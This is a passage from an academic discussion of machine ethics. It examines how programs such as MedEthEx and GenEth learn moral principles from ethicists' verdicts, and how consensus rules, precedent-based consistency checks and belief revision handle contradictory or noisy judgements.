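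Order may also change which principles philosophers accept, but this is less clear than its effect on their verdicts about cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers in the first study endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, against 46% after reading Push first. The 2015 study found no such difference (59% and 62%), though only 66 of its philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper replication. Later studies have confirmed the effect on verdicts, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

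An ethicist who trains GenEth enters cases one at a time, so the first case could influence the verdicts on the rest. The program might never detect this, because verdicts adjusted to fit the first one are consistent with it. A contradiction would appear only if a colleague started from a different case, or if the same ethicist started again months later.

### The same cases on later days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured occasion noise directly in members of the public. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, describing each patient by five features: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weight, and hours of work after the transplant. Participants faced 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, the researchers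 analysed the answers of 52 people. Six of the choices recurred twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of patients and features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

Boerstler and colleagues measured how stable each participant's answers were when the same choice recurred. Stability was the share of answers that went to the patient the participant chose more often, so it could range from 50% to 100%. On three easy choices, where over 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, average stability was at least 99%. On three controversial choices, it was between 86% and 88%. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six choices.

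Misclicks can't explain much of this, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste is also unlikely, since on the controversial choices people took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. The best predictor was how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that people were least consistent when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. Some may have had no preference between the two.

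The published figures allow a rough comparison between occasion noise and lasting disagreement. If a share *p* of all answers favours one patient, two randomly chosen people give different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Someone with stability *s* gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). If stability has mean *m* and standard deviation *σ* across people, the average of this second probability is 2(*m* − *m*² − *σ*²).

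| Controversial choice | Split of answers | Average stability | Two people differ | One person differs on two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63% to 37% | 85.8% | 47% | 20% |
| Second | 53% to 47% | 86.4% | 50% | 19% |
| Third | 72% to 28% | 87.9% | 40% | 17% |

The last two columns would be equal if everyone had the same underlying view, and the last column would be zero if nobody ever wavered. Based on the actual figures, about two-fifths of the disagreement between people on these choices appears to have been occasion noise, and the rest lasting differences. Those lasting differences are in pattern, not level, because neither of two shuffled patients is the harsher choice. MedEthEx's dilemma could also produce differences in level, since some ethicists may be readier than others to challenge any refusal.

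Boerstler and colleagues also trained a model on each participant's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible choices, while models of different people agreed on 73%, so people seemed to resemble themselves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. This comparison probably overstates how inconsistent people are. Each session model was trained on about 60 answers, whereas the models used to compare different people were trained on all of a person's sessions and so had less error of their own. Even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, the session models agreed only 89% of the time. Participants' answers to the recurring choices are better evidence because comparing them requires no model.

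### Noise or a change of mind

Several of the same researchers ran a larger study with eight features per patient. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the choice, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and they did so least when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. Similarly, in an earlier study that Boerstler and colleagues cite, 8% to 20% of people reversed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

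Keswani and colleagues also asked whether the changes were random. They modelled each person's answers in each session and sorted people by how stable their answers and models were. About half of the participants (196 people) had relatively stable answers, and their models grew simpler over time as they relied more on the features that mattered most to them. Another 55 gave unstable answers although their models hardly changed. The remaining 153 had unstable answers and unstable models, and the weight they gave to different features shifted considerably between sessions.

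For this last group, models trained on one session generally predicted later answers less accurately as more choices went by. That counts against pure occasion noise, which would make predictions about next week no worse than predictions about tomorrow. Something was drifting, though not necessarily people's moral views. Keswani and colleagues point out that the people whose models grew simpler may have been working out what they really thought, or may just have been getting tired and ignoring most of the list. They conclude that researchers can't distinguish these explanations from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

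A program's designers face the same difficulty when an ethicist gives two different verdicts on a case. If the difference is due to noise, the later verdict deserves no more trust than the earlier one, and it makes sense to ask again. If the ethicist has learned something in between, the designers should discard the earlier verdict.

The kidney studies presented cases much as MedEthEx does, with little more than a list of features. But the participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and many had probably never thought about kidney allocation before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied the right kind of expert, but used vivid stories chosen because they are known to sway people. None of these researchers gave ethicists the same cases again on later days. Ethicists who have spent years thinking about patients' refusals may well be more consistent than the public, although the philosophers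 who claimed expertise on trolley problems were not.

If ethicists changed their answers as often as Boerstler and colleagues' participants did, even a small case base would soon contain contradictions. Suppose an ethicist judges twenty cases twice. With easy cases, the chance of a different answer is about 1% per case, so the chance of at least one contradiction is roughly one in five. With controversial cases, the chance of a different answer is nearer 20%, so the ethicist would contradict about four earlier verdicts on average and have only about a 1% chance of contradicting none. These figures include only contradictions between verdicts on the same case. A changed verdict can also contradict verdicts on other cases, as the one on the misinformed antibiotic patient did.

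Keeping to easy cases would avoid most of this trouble, but Boerstler and colleagues note that hard cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two choices.

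## Admitting only cases on which ethicists agree

The Andersons' own policy is to keep to cases on which ethicists agree. If the ethicists have settled on a verdict before anyone enters it, most contradictions should never reach the program. For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues looked for dilemmas in which the duties conflict but ethicists agree on the right action, and they accept that a program can learn a principle only as far as the experts agree. This is the consensus rule. It is convenient for the learner, but the Andersons also defend it with an argument that has three premises:

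- Ethicists agree about many particular cases.
- People agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another.
- Machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

They conclude that the principles guiding machines should come from a consensus of ethicists, and they expect such a consensus in many of the areas where autonomous machines are likely to work.

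### Agreement about particular cases

Anderson and Anderson argue that in many particular dilemmas, ethicists agree both on which features matter and on what to do. They direct this claim against relativists, who say that an action can be right only relative to a society or an individual. Ethicists don't need to share a moral theory to agree in this way. A utilitarian and a follower of Ross can both want a robot to fetch a nurse for a resident in pain, for different reasons.

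Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) are more doubtful in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. They see no reason to expect that every philosophical perspective, let alone the general public, would accept any one account of an ethically aligned machine, because people disagree about what is ethically desirable or even acceptable. This is a serious objection to anyone who wants a complete account. The Andersons admit that some domains have no consensus, and they only need enough clear cases to learn from. Whether there are enough is an empirical question, but at first, in 2006, they assumed that their own ethicist's views reflected a general consensus.

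Cave and colleagues add that societies often use courts, votes, mediation and public consultation to reach positions that individuals accept as good enough for collective action. Such compromises are easier to find than agreement, but they don't satisfy the consensus rule. A doctor who follows a hospital policy after losing a vote on it still thinks the policy is wrong. If she trained the program, her verdicts would contradict those of the colleagues who outvoted her.

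### Machines and people

One reason people might agree more easily about machines is that a robot has no claims of its own to weigh. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson says that designers needn't worry about respecting a machine's autonomy until it shows the qualities of a full ethical agent. Until then, a dilemma between a patient and a robot involves only one party whose interests count, instead of the two in a dilemma between people.

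But machines often have to choose between people. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) gives the example of a driverless car that cannot avoid a crash, where there is plenty of moral disagreement about whom the car should prioritise. Unlike the car, the passenger and the pedestrian have claims, and people who disagree about how to weigh those claims will disagree about what the car should do.

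For a long time the Andersons held that machines should not act autonomously where life-and-death decisions arise, because even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the factors involved. This restriction protects the premise of agreement among ethicists by limiting the machines to which it applies.

In the interview, however, Susan Anderson makes an exception for driverless cars. She argues that everyone agrees causing the least harm matters, and that driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who are often tired or distracted. But the public resists them, partly because one killed someone in Arizona. She therefore suggests asking the public what the cars should do in various fatal scenarios and adopting the majority's view, probably separately for each society.

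Her argument that the cars would lead to fewer deaths is a good one, but accepting it means abandoning the consensus rule for some of the most contested decisions a machine could face. She also argues that humans would still make the life-and-death decisions, since the cars would follow rules that humans gave them. But the same would be true of any machine that learned its principle from human verdicts, including the machines that the original restriction was meant to exclude.

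### Leaving disagreements to people

The Andersons have worded their ban on contested decisions in two ways. In 2014 they ruled out decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, rule out decisions on which there is "no consensus at present". The later wording is stricter, since ethicists can lack a consensus merely because some of them misread the question. It also makes the ban temporary, which fits the Andersons' hope that GenEth will help ethicists resolve their disagreements.

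Robinson objects that if artificial agents never made contested decisions, we would lose most of their potential benefits, such as their speed and their ability to process complex data. Restricting machines to giving advice does not solve the problem, since advice also affects people in morally significant ways. She treats the search for agreement as a first step that removes some of the disagreement, after which designers need another method for the rest. She expects much disagreement to remain, because people who agree about some of the moral facts in a situation seldom agree about all the relevant ones. Even if everyone accepted consequentialism, the view that choices should be judged by their expected consequences, they would probably disagree about which version is right.

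How much the ban restricts a machine depends on its job. A robot that fetches books and reminds people to take their pills can do most of its work without making a contested decision. Susan Anderson relaxes the ban for driverless cars, which can't do the same.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons' main evidence of consensus is their Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. An ethicist and the program respond to the same dilemmas, and the program passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's. The Andersons don't say how many matches are enough.

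Five ethicists, one of whom was the project's own, answered 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, MedEthEx's dilemma about refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Seventeen of the questions (about 60%) repeated cases from which GenEth had learned its principles. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. One ethicist agreed with the program on every question, and the other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions.

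The ethicist who never disagreed was the one who worked on the project. This was to be expected on the training cases, because the principles were built to fit them. Without this person's answers, the match falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. Only the four outside ethicists' answers to the eleven new questions, 44 of the 140, show whether other people accept what the principles infer beyond the training cases.

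The totals also show how the ethicists divided. The 17 mismatches were spread over 11 dilemmas, and a majority never opposed the program, so each of the 11 had one or two dissenters. For the mismatches to total 17, five dilemmas must have had one dissenter and six must have had two. Assuming each question offered two options, the splits were as follows.

| Split among the five ethicists | Dilemmas | Answers against the program | Split without the project's ethicist |
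|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17 | 0 | 4 to 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 to 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 6 | 12 | 2 to 2 |

Anderson and Anderson say that the majority agreement on all 28 dilemmas "shows a consensus among these ethicists". So they count a majority as a consensus, even when it is three to two. In the six closest dilemmas, the four outside ethicists were tied, so the majority depends on the project's ethicist.

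A stricter definition of agreement would exclude much of the material. Requiring agreement from four of the five ethicists would leave 22 dilemmas, and requiring it from all five would leave 17. Unanimity also lets any one ethicist exclude a case, so enlarging the panel can only reduce the number of cases that pass. The ethicist who disagreed with the program most often would alone have excluded seven dilemmas.

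The same splits give a rough measure of how often ethicists disagree with each other. Two of the five picked at random would disagree on 20% of the questions on average, or 23% if both were outsiders. That is a lot, given that most of the questions came from cases the Andersons had already treated as settled.

Ethicists disagreed most in the domain of refused treatment, the dilemma the Andersons had started with because they thought medical ethicists agreed more than other ethicists. The Andersons respond that this is an ethically sensitive area where a machine is less likely to work anyway, and they are encouraged by the clearer agreement in the other three domains. Their result fits the claim that people agree more readily about machines, since the treatment dilemma concerns a health worker and the others concern machines. But the domains also differ in what is at stake, which could explain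 the difference in agreement. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving ethicists two versions of the same dilemma, one with a doctor and one with a robot in the doctor's place.

Anderson and Anderson also believe that they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features more explicit. This would help if some ethicists had misread the questions. But it would also draw the ethicists' attention to the features that the principle uses, making it harder to find out whether they think other features matter.

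### How a principle spreads into excluded choices

Even if the Andersons' three premises are all true, the consensus rule doesn't achieve its purpose. The ban concerns the decisions a machine makes, but the rule restricts only the verdicts the machine learns from. A machine can learn a principle entirely from cases on which ethicists agree and still use it to decide cases on which they disagree.

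MedEthEx's principle decides fourteen cases beyond those it was trained on. Twelve of these verdicts follow from the training verdicts, so extending the principle to those twelve cases is harmless. If everyone scores the duties in the same way, each derived verdict should have at least as much support as the training verdict it came from.

The other two are refusals that are not fully autonomous and would cause harm but no loss of benefit. Suppose ethicists are evenly divided on whether the doctor should accept such a refusal when the harm is slight. The consensus rule keeps the case out of the case base, but under the principle, the doctor should still try again. Excluding the case therefore has the same effect as storing it with the verdict "try again", which the principle already fits, so the rule unintentionally favors the half of the ethicists who would give that verdict.

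Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that clauses can extend beyond their training cases in a "somewhat speculative" way. They think it safe to assume that a clause is right about the extra cases until contrary evidence appears, when the program can modify it. That is reasonable if such evidence can reach the program. But the consensus rule keeps contested verdicts out of the case base, so they can never be used to correct the principle, and its speculative clauses are hardest to correct where ethicists are most divided.

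The driving example shows the same problem in a larger domain. One of the six training verdicts is that the car should take control from a driver who is greatly exceeding the speed limit with no apparent excuse. From this the program learned a clause under which an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher than the alternative on keeping to the speed limit and at most 1 lower on preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver is only slightly over the limit. If taking control scores 1 on the speed limit and leaving the driver in control scores −1, then taking control scores 2 higher on the speed limit, 2 lower on the driver's autonomy and the same on everything else. The clause covers this case too, so under it the car should take control.

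None of the six verdicts requires that answer, since an ethicist could say that the car should leave the driver alone without contradicting any of them. The Ethical Turing Test included a question about mild speeding, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, so the guess presumably had some support. But the program would have made the same guess even if most of the ethicists had opposed it.

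### Passing hard cases to a person

The consensus rule keeps machines out of contested decisions only if it is combined with abstention. The Andersons built an adviser before an autonomous machine partly because experts don't agree on the answer to every dilemma, and an adviser can leave the difficult decisions to its user.

In this design, the user answers questions about the patient, and an interface converts the answers into a level of satisfaction or violation for each duty. The program then checks whether one action is preferable to all the others under the principle. If so, the program presents that action as the correct one; otherwise, the user has to decide without a recommendation.

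This never happens with MedEthEx's learned principle. The doctor can still reject the advice, but cannot tell the two guesses from the sixteen answers that the training verdicts determine.

The test for contradictions is a better way to decide when to abstain. For each new choice, the program could compare both possible verdicts with the stored cases. If only one contradicts a stored case, the program gives the other. If neither does, the stored verdicts don't settle the question, and the program abstains. MedEthEx would then decide sixteen cases and leave two to the doctor, and the driving program would make no recommendation about the driver who is slightly over the limit. But the program could no longer generalise beyond what its verdicts imply. With many duties and few cases, it might abstain most of the time.

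Designers could also record contested cases instead of discarding them, so that a program can take the disagreement into account. Anderson and Anderson consider a similar idea, attaching a degree of certainty to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. A program could then abstain whenever the relevant clause rested on a narrow majority.

At present, GenEth's principles can fail to capture even an obvious reason to abstain. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back. Under one clause of the driving principle, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane. Under another, it is preferable if it does better at preventing imminent harm, so steering back and leaving the driver in control are each preferable to the other. Ethicists would hardly disagree about this case, but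 none of the six training cases sets these two duties against each other. The Andersons count actions that are preferable to each other as equally good, and they allow a machine to choose any of the actions ranked equal best. Michael Anderson says in the interview that when duties are closely tied, the machine can pick either action once time runs out. Picking either is sensible for a robot choosing between two errands, but dangerous when the tie results from a missing training case.

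Abstention also requires someone who can take over in time, and the handover must not itself be one of the disputed actions. The 2015 paper describes an imaginary care robot, EthEl, and a resident who ignores its second reminder to take his medicine. A doctor has said the resident will soon be in great pain without it, so EthEl tells a nurse. EthEl's principle ranks telling the nurse above accepting another delay, so the robot is acting on its principle rather than abstaining. If ethicists disagreed about whether to report such refusals, EthEl couldn't stay neutral by asking the nurse what to do, because asking would reveal the refusal. Likewise, a car that declines to decide whether to take control leaves the driver in control, which is one of the two options.

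Doctors disagree even when they have plenty of time. One may accept a refusal that another would challenge, so the patient's treatment depends on who is on duty. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson says that machine ethics offers consistent, impartial treatment of like cases. A system that abstains gives up that advantage in the cases where people's judgments vary the most.

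### Agreement filters in later datasets

Researchers have since used agreement to select moral questions for much larger collections. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgments. Some examples are accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept an account only if at least 100 people had voted and at least 95% of them agreed.

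This is a far stricter standard than requiring three out of five ethicists to agree, although the voters are members of the public who chose to take part. A model trained to label such accounts as wrong or not wrong will still label an excluded account that divided its readers, unless its designers let it abstain.

*MoReBench*, which Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, contains 1,000 moral scenarios, many of which have more than one defensible answer. It therefore assesses a model's reasoning and doesn't require a particular verdict. Experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about each scenario, such as whether an answer identifies the important considerations and weighs them against each other. Disputed dilemmas can be included as long as the experts can say what good reasoning about them involves. This works for a test, but not for training a program like GenEth,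 which needs a verdict for every case.

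## Turning away verdicts that conflict with earlier ones

Requiring a panel to agree in advance keeps most contradictions out of a case base, but it also keeps out contested cases. A less demanding policy, the consistency rule, lets each judge enter verdicts independently and rejects only those that contradict one already stored. Common law courts follow a version of this rule, since the doctrine of precedent requires later decisions to be consistent with earlier ones.

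Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, philosophers at the University of Maryland, proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire norms in the same way. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), the university's announcement of a talk by Canavotto, describes norms that build up bit by bit from many people's decisions in response to particular circumstances, without anyone having to write them down in advance. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot childminder as one possible application. Parents, rather than ethicists, would probably train such a robot, but they can contradict each other just as easily.

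### Factors, reasons and priorities

The proposal uses Horty's reason model of precedent, which Canavotto sets out in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022). The model describes a situation by its factors, which are relevant facts that each favour one side. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. Judges give a verdict and a reason for it, which may include only some of the factors in the winner's favour.

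Each verdict gives the stated reason priority over all the losing side's factors in that situation. The stated reason must then also outweigh any smaller selection of those factors, and so must any larger reason for the winning side that includes it. In symbols, a verdict with reason *U* sets *V* < *W* (*W* outweighs *V*) whenever *V* is a reason for the loser that was present in the situation and *W* is a reason for the winner that includes *U*. A case base is inconsistent if it sets both *V* < *W* and *W* < *V* for some pair of reasons.

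Suppose a girl asks the robot whether she can play outside, and the robot asks a parent. She has finished her homework, a friend is waiting, and it is raining. Her mother says yes, because the homework is done. Her mother's answer gives finished homework priority over rain. The mother didn't give the friend as a reason, so the priority also holds when no friend is waiting.

A week later the girl has finished her homework again and it is raining again, but nobody is waiting for her and she has a cold. This time the robot asks her father, who says she must stay in because of the rain. His verdict gives rain priority over finished homework, which contradicts the mother's. (Canavotto gives this example in abstract symbols, without the family or the weather.)

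Two verdicts for opposite sides contradict each other exactly when the reason for each was also present in the other situation. In the homework example, the homework was finished and it rained on both days. To find such contradictions, a program only has to compare verdicts in pairs, as with duty differences.

The robot must therefore refuse the father's verdict as he stated it. But he can still keep his daughter indoors if he gives her cold as the reason, or the rain and the cold together. She was healthy when her mother let her out, so no earlier case ranks homework above a cold. Lawyers call this distinguishing a case. The consistency rule often excludes a judge's reason but still allows the same verdict for a different reason.

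The rule forces a verdict only when the judge can't point to a difference that matters. If the homework is done, it is raining and there are no other factors, the father has to let her out. If no stored verdict applies, he can decide either way, and his decision then binds both parents.

### What stating a reason changes

MedEthEx and GenEth store verdicts without reasons, as Horty's simpler result model does. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that a verdict in that model means only that all the winner's factors together outweigh all the loser's. On this reading the parents don't contradict each other, because the mother's verdict means that homework and a friend together outweigh rain, and the father's means that rain and a cold together outweigh homework.

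A narrow reason makes a verdict apply to more situations, which lets a robot learn faster from a busy parent but also creates more chances for conflict with other verdicts. Under these definitions, stated reasons can only add inconsistencies, because narrowing a reason adds priorities and never removes any. Morello and Ciabattoni suggest, however, that stated reasons resolve some inconsistencies.

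The model also assumes that a factor always favours the same side. In the model, rain counts against going out even during a heatwave when the girl would love to get wet. Some philosophers reject this assumption. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) describes an extreme holist view on which a fact can be a reason for an action in one context and against it in another. A holist would say that a heatwave makes rain a reason to go out, but the model can only add the heat as a separate factor in favour of going out.

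### Why order matters

When judges have no further factors to cite, the consistency rule requires the program to reject any verdict that contradicts one it has already stored. For example, the verdict that the doctor should try again with the cancer patient, (2, 2, −2), contradicts the verdict that the doctor should accept the misinformed antibiotic patient's refusal, (−4, −4, 2). If the program stores the cancer verdict first, it rejects the antibiotic verdict, and vice versa.

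The antibiotic patient stands to lose as much as anyone in MedEthEx's domain, and his refusal is not fully autonomous. If the doctor should accept even his refusal, the doctor should accept every other refusal too, so this one verdict settles all eighteen possible cases.

This verdict contradicts two of MedEthEx's four training verdicts, the ones on the cancer patient and the surgery patient. If the program receives all five, the order in which they arrive determines which principle the doctors get.

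| What the program receives first | Verdicts it refuses | Cases settled for accepting | Cases settled for trying again | Open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer or surgery verdict | Misinformed antibiotic | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Misinformed antibiotic verdict | Cancer and surgery | 18 | 0 | 0 |

If the five verdicts arrive in random order, the antibiotic verdict has a one in three chance of coming before both verdicts that conflict with it. The program will then reject every later verdict that a doctor should try again, however many ethicists give it. If the antibiotic verdict was a mistake, the program will keep it and reject the verdicts that could have revealed the mistake.

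Rejecting verdicts that conflict with earlier ones keeps the case base consistent. Unless the program records the verdicts it rejected, anyone who inspects the case base later could easily mistake this consistency for agreement among the ethicists.

### Does the earlier verdict deserve its power?

Courts have good reasons to follow earlier decisions. One is fairness. If a court ruled for one plaintiff last year, a plaintiff with an equally strong claim can reasonably expect to win this year. Another is predictability, because people sign contracts and make plans expecting courts to keep applying the same rules. Both reasons apply even to a decision that was slightly wrong, and both depend on the order of events, since people can only rely on decisions that already exist.

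Neither reason matters much while ethicists are still training a program. MedEthEx had not yet advised any patients when it learned from the cancer verdict, so changing that verdict would not have been unfair to anyone. Once doctors and patients rely on the program's principle, fairness and predictability are reasons not to change it often, but they are not reasons to favor whichever verdict an ethicist entered first.

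The ethicists are also trying to find the right answer, which doesn't depend on which verdict came first. An earlier verdict is no more reliable than a later one if the difference is noise, and probably less reliable if the ethicist has learned something in between. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found are a further problem, because the consistency rule would make the first case's influence permanent.

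A parent might give a better defence of the rule for the childminder. Children rely on household rules, and they notice when one parent forbids what the other allowed. Many of these questions also have no single correct answer, so keeping to the same rule may matter more than which rule the parents choose. Going with the first verdict is then a reasonable way to settle on a convention. This defence doesn't extend to whether a doctor should accept a confused patient's fatal decision, because there it matters more that the verdict is right.

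### Overruling, mistakes and rank

A court's decision can later lose its force, and *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) models two ways this can happen. One is overruling, in which a court with the power to do so decides a similar dispute the other way. In the model, a higher court can always overrule a lower one, but a court can overrule itself only under special conditions. The UK Supreme Court, for example, usually sits in a larger panel than normal when it departs from its own precedents.

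A decision can also lose its force if the court reached it *per incuriam*, unaware of a precedent that bound it. The same court may then disregard the decision, but lower courts must still follow it.

If conflicting precedents remain after these exceptions, Di Florio and colleagues rank them by court and then by date, so that the latest decision of the highest court prevails. They prefer later decisions because political, economic or social changes may affect how a court approaches a precedent.

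Their main example, loosely based on the civil courts of England and Wales, shows how these rules combine. The Supreme Court decides for a plaintiff and later overrules that decision. The Court of Appeal then decides for another plaintiff, although the new ruling requires the opposite, so this decision is *per incuriam*. In its next dispute, the Court of Appeal disregards its own mistake and decides for the defendant. Both of the Court of Appeal's decisions apply to a later dispute in the High Court. The High Court can't ignore the mistaken one, because a higher court made it, but it follows the other because that one is more recent, and the defendant wins.

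The ranking can still produce ties. Di Florio and colleagues let decisions from the same day or week count as simultaneous, because one court may not have had access to the other's reasons. If two such decisions come from the same court and conflict, the ranking does not settle which takes precedence.

Some of this would transfer well to machine ethics. A hospital could let a larger panel of ethicists overrule a verdict that one of them gave alone. It could also treat a verdict as *per incuriam* if the ethicist didn't know that a colleague had already judged a similar case, and ask for a new one.

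Ranking verdicts is harder to transfer. If verdicts are ranked by date, the outcome still depends on their order, but the last verdict wins instead of the first. That helps if ethicists' judgment improves with time, but not if they just keep changing their minds. Ranking by authority removes the dependence on order, but ethicists have no equivalent of a Supreme Court, and a hospital that created one would have to justify its choice of members.

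### Case bases that already contain contradictions

The consistency rule works only if the program applies it from the beginning. Morello and Ciabattoni imagine a robot whose precedents come from questionnaires completed by its users. Users' moral intuitions differ, so their answers will almost certainly contradict each other before the robot makes its first decision. The original rule requires the case base to be consistent after each new decision, but adding a decision cannot make an inconsistent case base consistent. The rule therefore forbids every decision, a result Canavotto calls absurd.

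She studies a more general rule that Horty suggested in 2011. A new decision may leave existing inconsistencies in place but must not add any. If inc(Γ) is the set of all pairs of reasons that the case base Γ ranks in both directions, a new case *c* is acceptable if and only if inc(Γ ∪ {*c*}) ⊆ inc(Γ). For a consistent case base, this is the same as the original rule.

Suppose the robot stored both parents' verdicts without checking them. In each situation below, the girl has finished her homework and it is raining.

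| Other factors | Let her out | Keep her in |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed |
| A friend is waiting | Allowed | Not allowed |
| She has a cold | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A friend is waiting and she has a cold | Allowed if the reason includes the friend | Allowed if the reason includes the cold |

The contradictory verdicts still impose some limits. When a friend is waiting and the girl is healthy, the robot has to let her out, as her mother did. Her father's verdict can't justify keeping her in, because no friend was waiting when he gave it. If a friend is waiting and the girl has a cold, either decision is acceptable, but the rain alone no longer justifies keeping her in, and the homework alone no longer justifies letting her out.

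Canavotto proves that the program only has to look for two kinds of stored verdict. A defeater is a verdict for the opposite side that contradicts the new decision. A supporter is a verdict for the same side that prevailed against all the opposing factors present now, and whose reason is part of the new reason. The program must refuse a decision that has a defeater and no supporter, and can accept any other.

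She also proves that at least one decision is always acceptable, no matter how badly the stored verdicts conflict. The strongest possible decision to let the girl out cites every factor in favour. If the program has to refuse it, some stored verdict for keeping her in must be a defeater. The reason for that verdict is present again today, and it previously outweighed every factor that now favours going out. These same two facts make the verdict a supporter of keeping her in for all the reasons on that side, so the program can accept that decision.

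The check also takes little computation. Applying the definition directly would require comparing every possible reason on one side with every possible reason on the other. With ten factors on each side, that is 2²⁰ pairs, or more than a million. Looking for defeaters and supporters takes at most one comparison for each stored verdict on the opposite side and two for each on the same side. For a hundred verdicts split equally between the sides, that is at most 150 comparisons, however many factors there are.

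The same idea works for duty differences. A stored case is a defeater if it contradicts the new one, and a supporter if the new case is at least as high on every duty. Suppose MedEthEx had stored its four training verdicts and the verdict on the misinformed antibiotic patient. In thirteen of the eighteen cases, accepting the refusal would be the only acceptable answer. The training verdicts alone settle the other five in favour of trying again, but with the added verdict both answers would be acceptable. The contradiction affects only those five cases, whatever the order of the verdicts.

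However, the thirteen include the two cases that the training verdicts left open. The antibiotic verdict now decides both, because no stored verdict supports trying again in either. Two training verdicts contradict the antibiotic verdict, which is a good reason to doubt it everywhere, but Canavotto's rule gives it full weight wherever no stored verdict directly opposes it.

In the disputed cases, the program still needs a way to choose. Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that has fewer defeaters than its rival and at least as many supporters, which amounts to counting verdicts. The program could also abstain whenever precedents conflict. *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, by Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, tests versions of both methods on conflicting American court decisions.

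### Explaining a decision drawn from conflicting verdicts

Parents may find it hard to trust a robot that relies on contradictory instructions. In *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025) developed a method for explaining decisions under Canavotto's rule. Each explanation is a debate in which the two sides take turns bringing in more of the facts.

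One of Canavotto's examples is about people who moved abroad and want to change where they pay income tax. Mr A and Mrs B had each spent only a month in the new country and had a permanent job there. Mr A lost because his stay was so short. Mrs B, who also had a local bank account, won because of her job. Mr C has also spent a month abroad and has a permanent job, but he still owns a house in his home country.

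The explanation starts with Mr C's short stay, which favours his home country. Mr C's side replies that he also has a job, which is why Mrs B won. The home country answers that, unlike Mrs B, he kept his house. Mr C's side has no further facts, so the home country wins. The home country also wins if the debate starts from Mr C's job, because it can point out that Mr A had a job and lost, and nothing else in Mr C's situation overcomes that objection.

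Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that a decision is obligatory exactly when a successful debate exists for that side and none exists for the other. The debate is a useful explanation because it shows that the house made the difference, so a person who thinks the house is irrelevant can challenge the decision there. But it can't show whether Mr A or Mrs B should have won in the first place.

### Which belief should give way?

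Logicians have studied the same problem as a question about belief. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory, now called AGM, of how a rational agent should change its beliefs. Its success postulate requires the agent to accept every new piece of information. If the information contradicts the agent's existing beliefs, the agent has to give up some of them.

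A program that followed the success postulate would store the verdict on the misinformed antibiotic patient and drop the verdicts on the cancer and surgery patients. The consistency rule does the opposite, but the result under either rule depends just as much on the order in which verdicts arrive. If the cancer verdict arrived again, the program following the success postulate would store it and drop the antibiotic verdict.

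Later theories allow the agent to refuse new information. In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent has a core of protected beliefs and ignores any information that contradicts them. It accepts all other information, giving up unprotected beliefs where necessary. In credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues introduced in 2001, the agent accepts information only if it belongs to a set of credible statements, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged.

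The consistency rule is a form of screened revision in which every verdict joins the protected core as soon as the program stores it. The theory doesn't require such a large core. A hospital could protect only the verdicts that several ethicists gave independently, or that an ethicist repeated weeks later without a reminder. A new verdict could then replace an old one only if the old one lacked this support. This policy is better because it protects verdicts for reasons that have some connection to whether they are right. If two unprotected verdicts conflicted, their order would still matter.

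### Changing the old verdict

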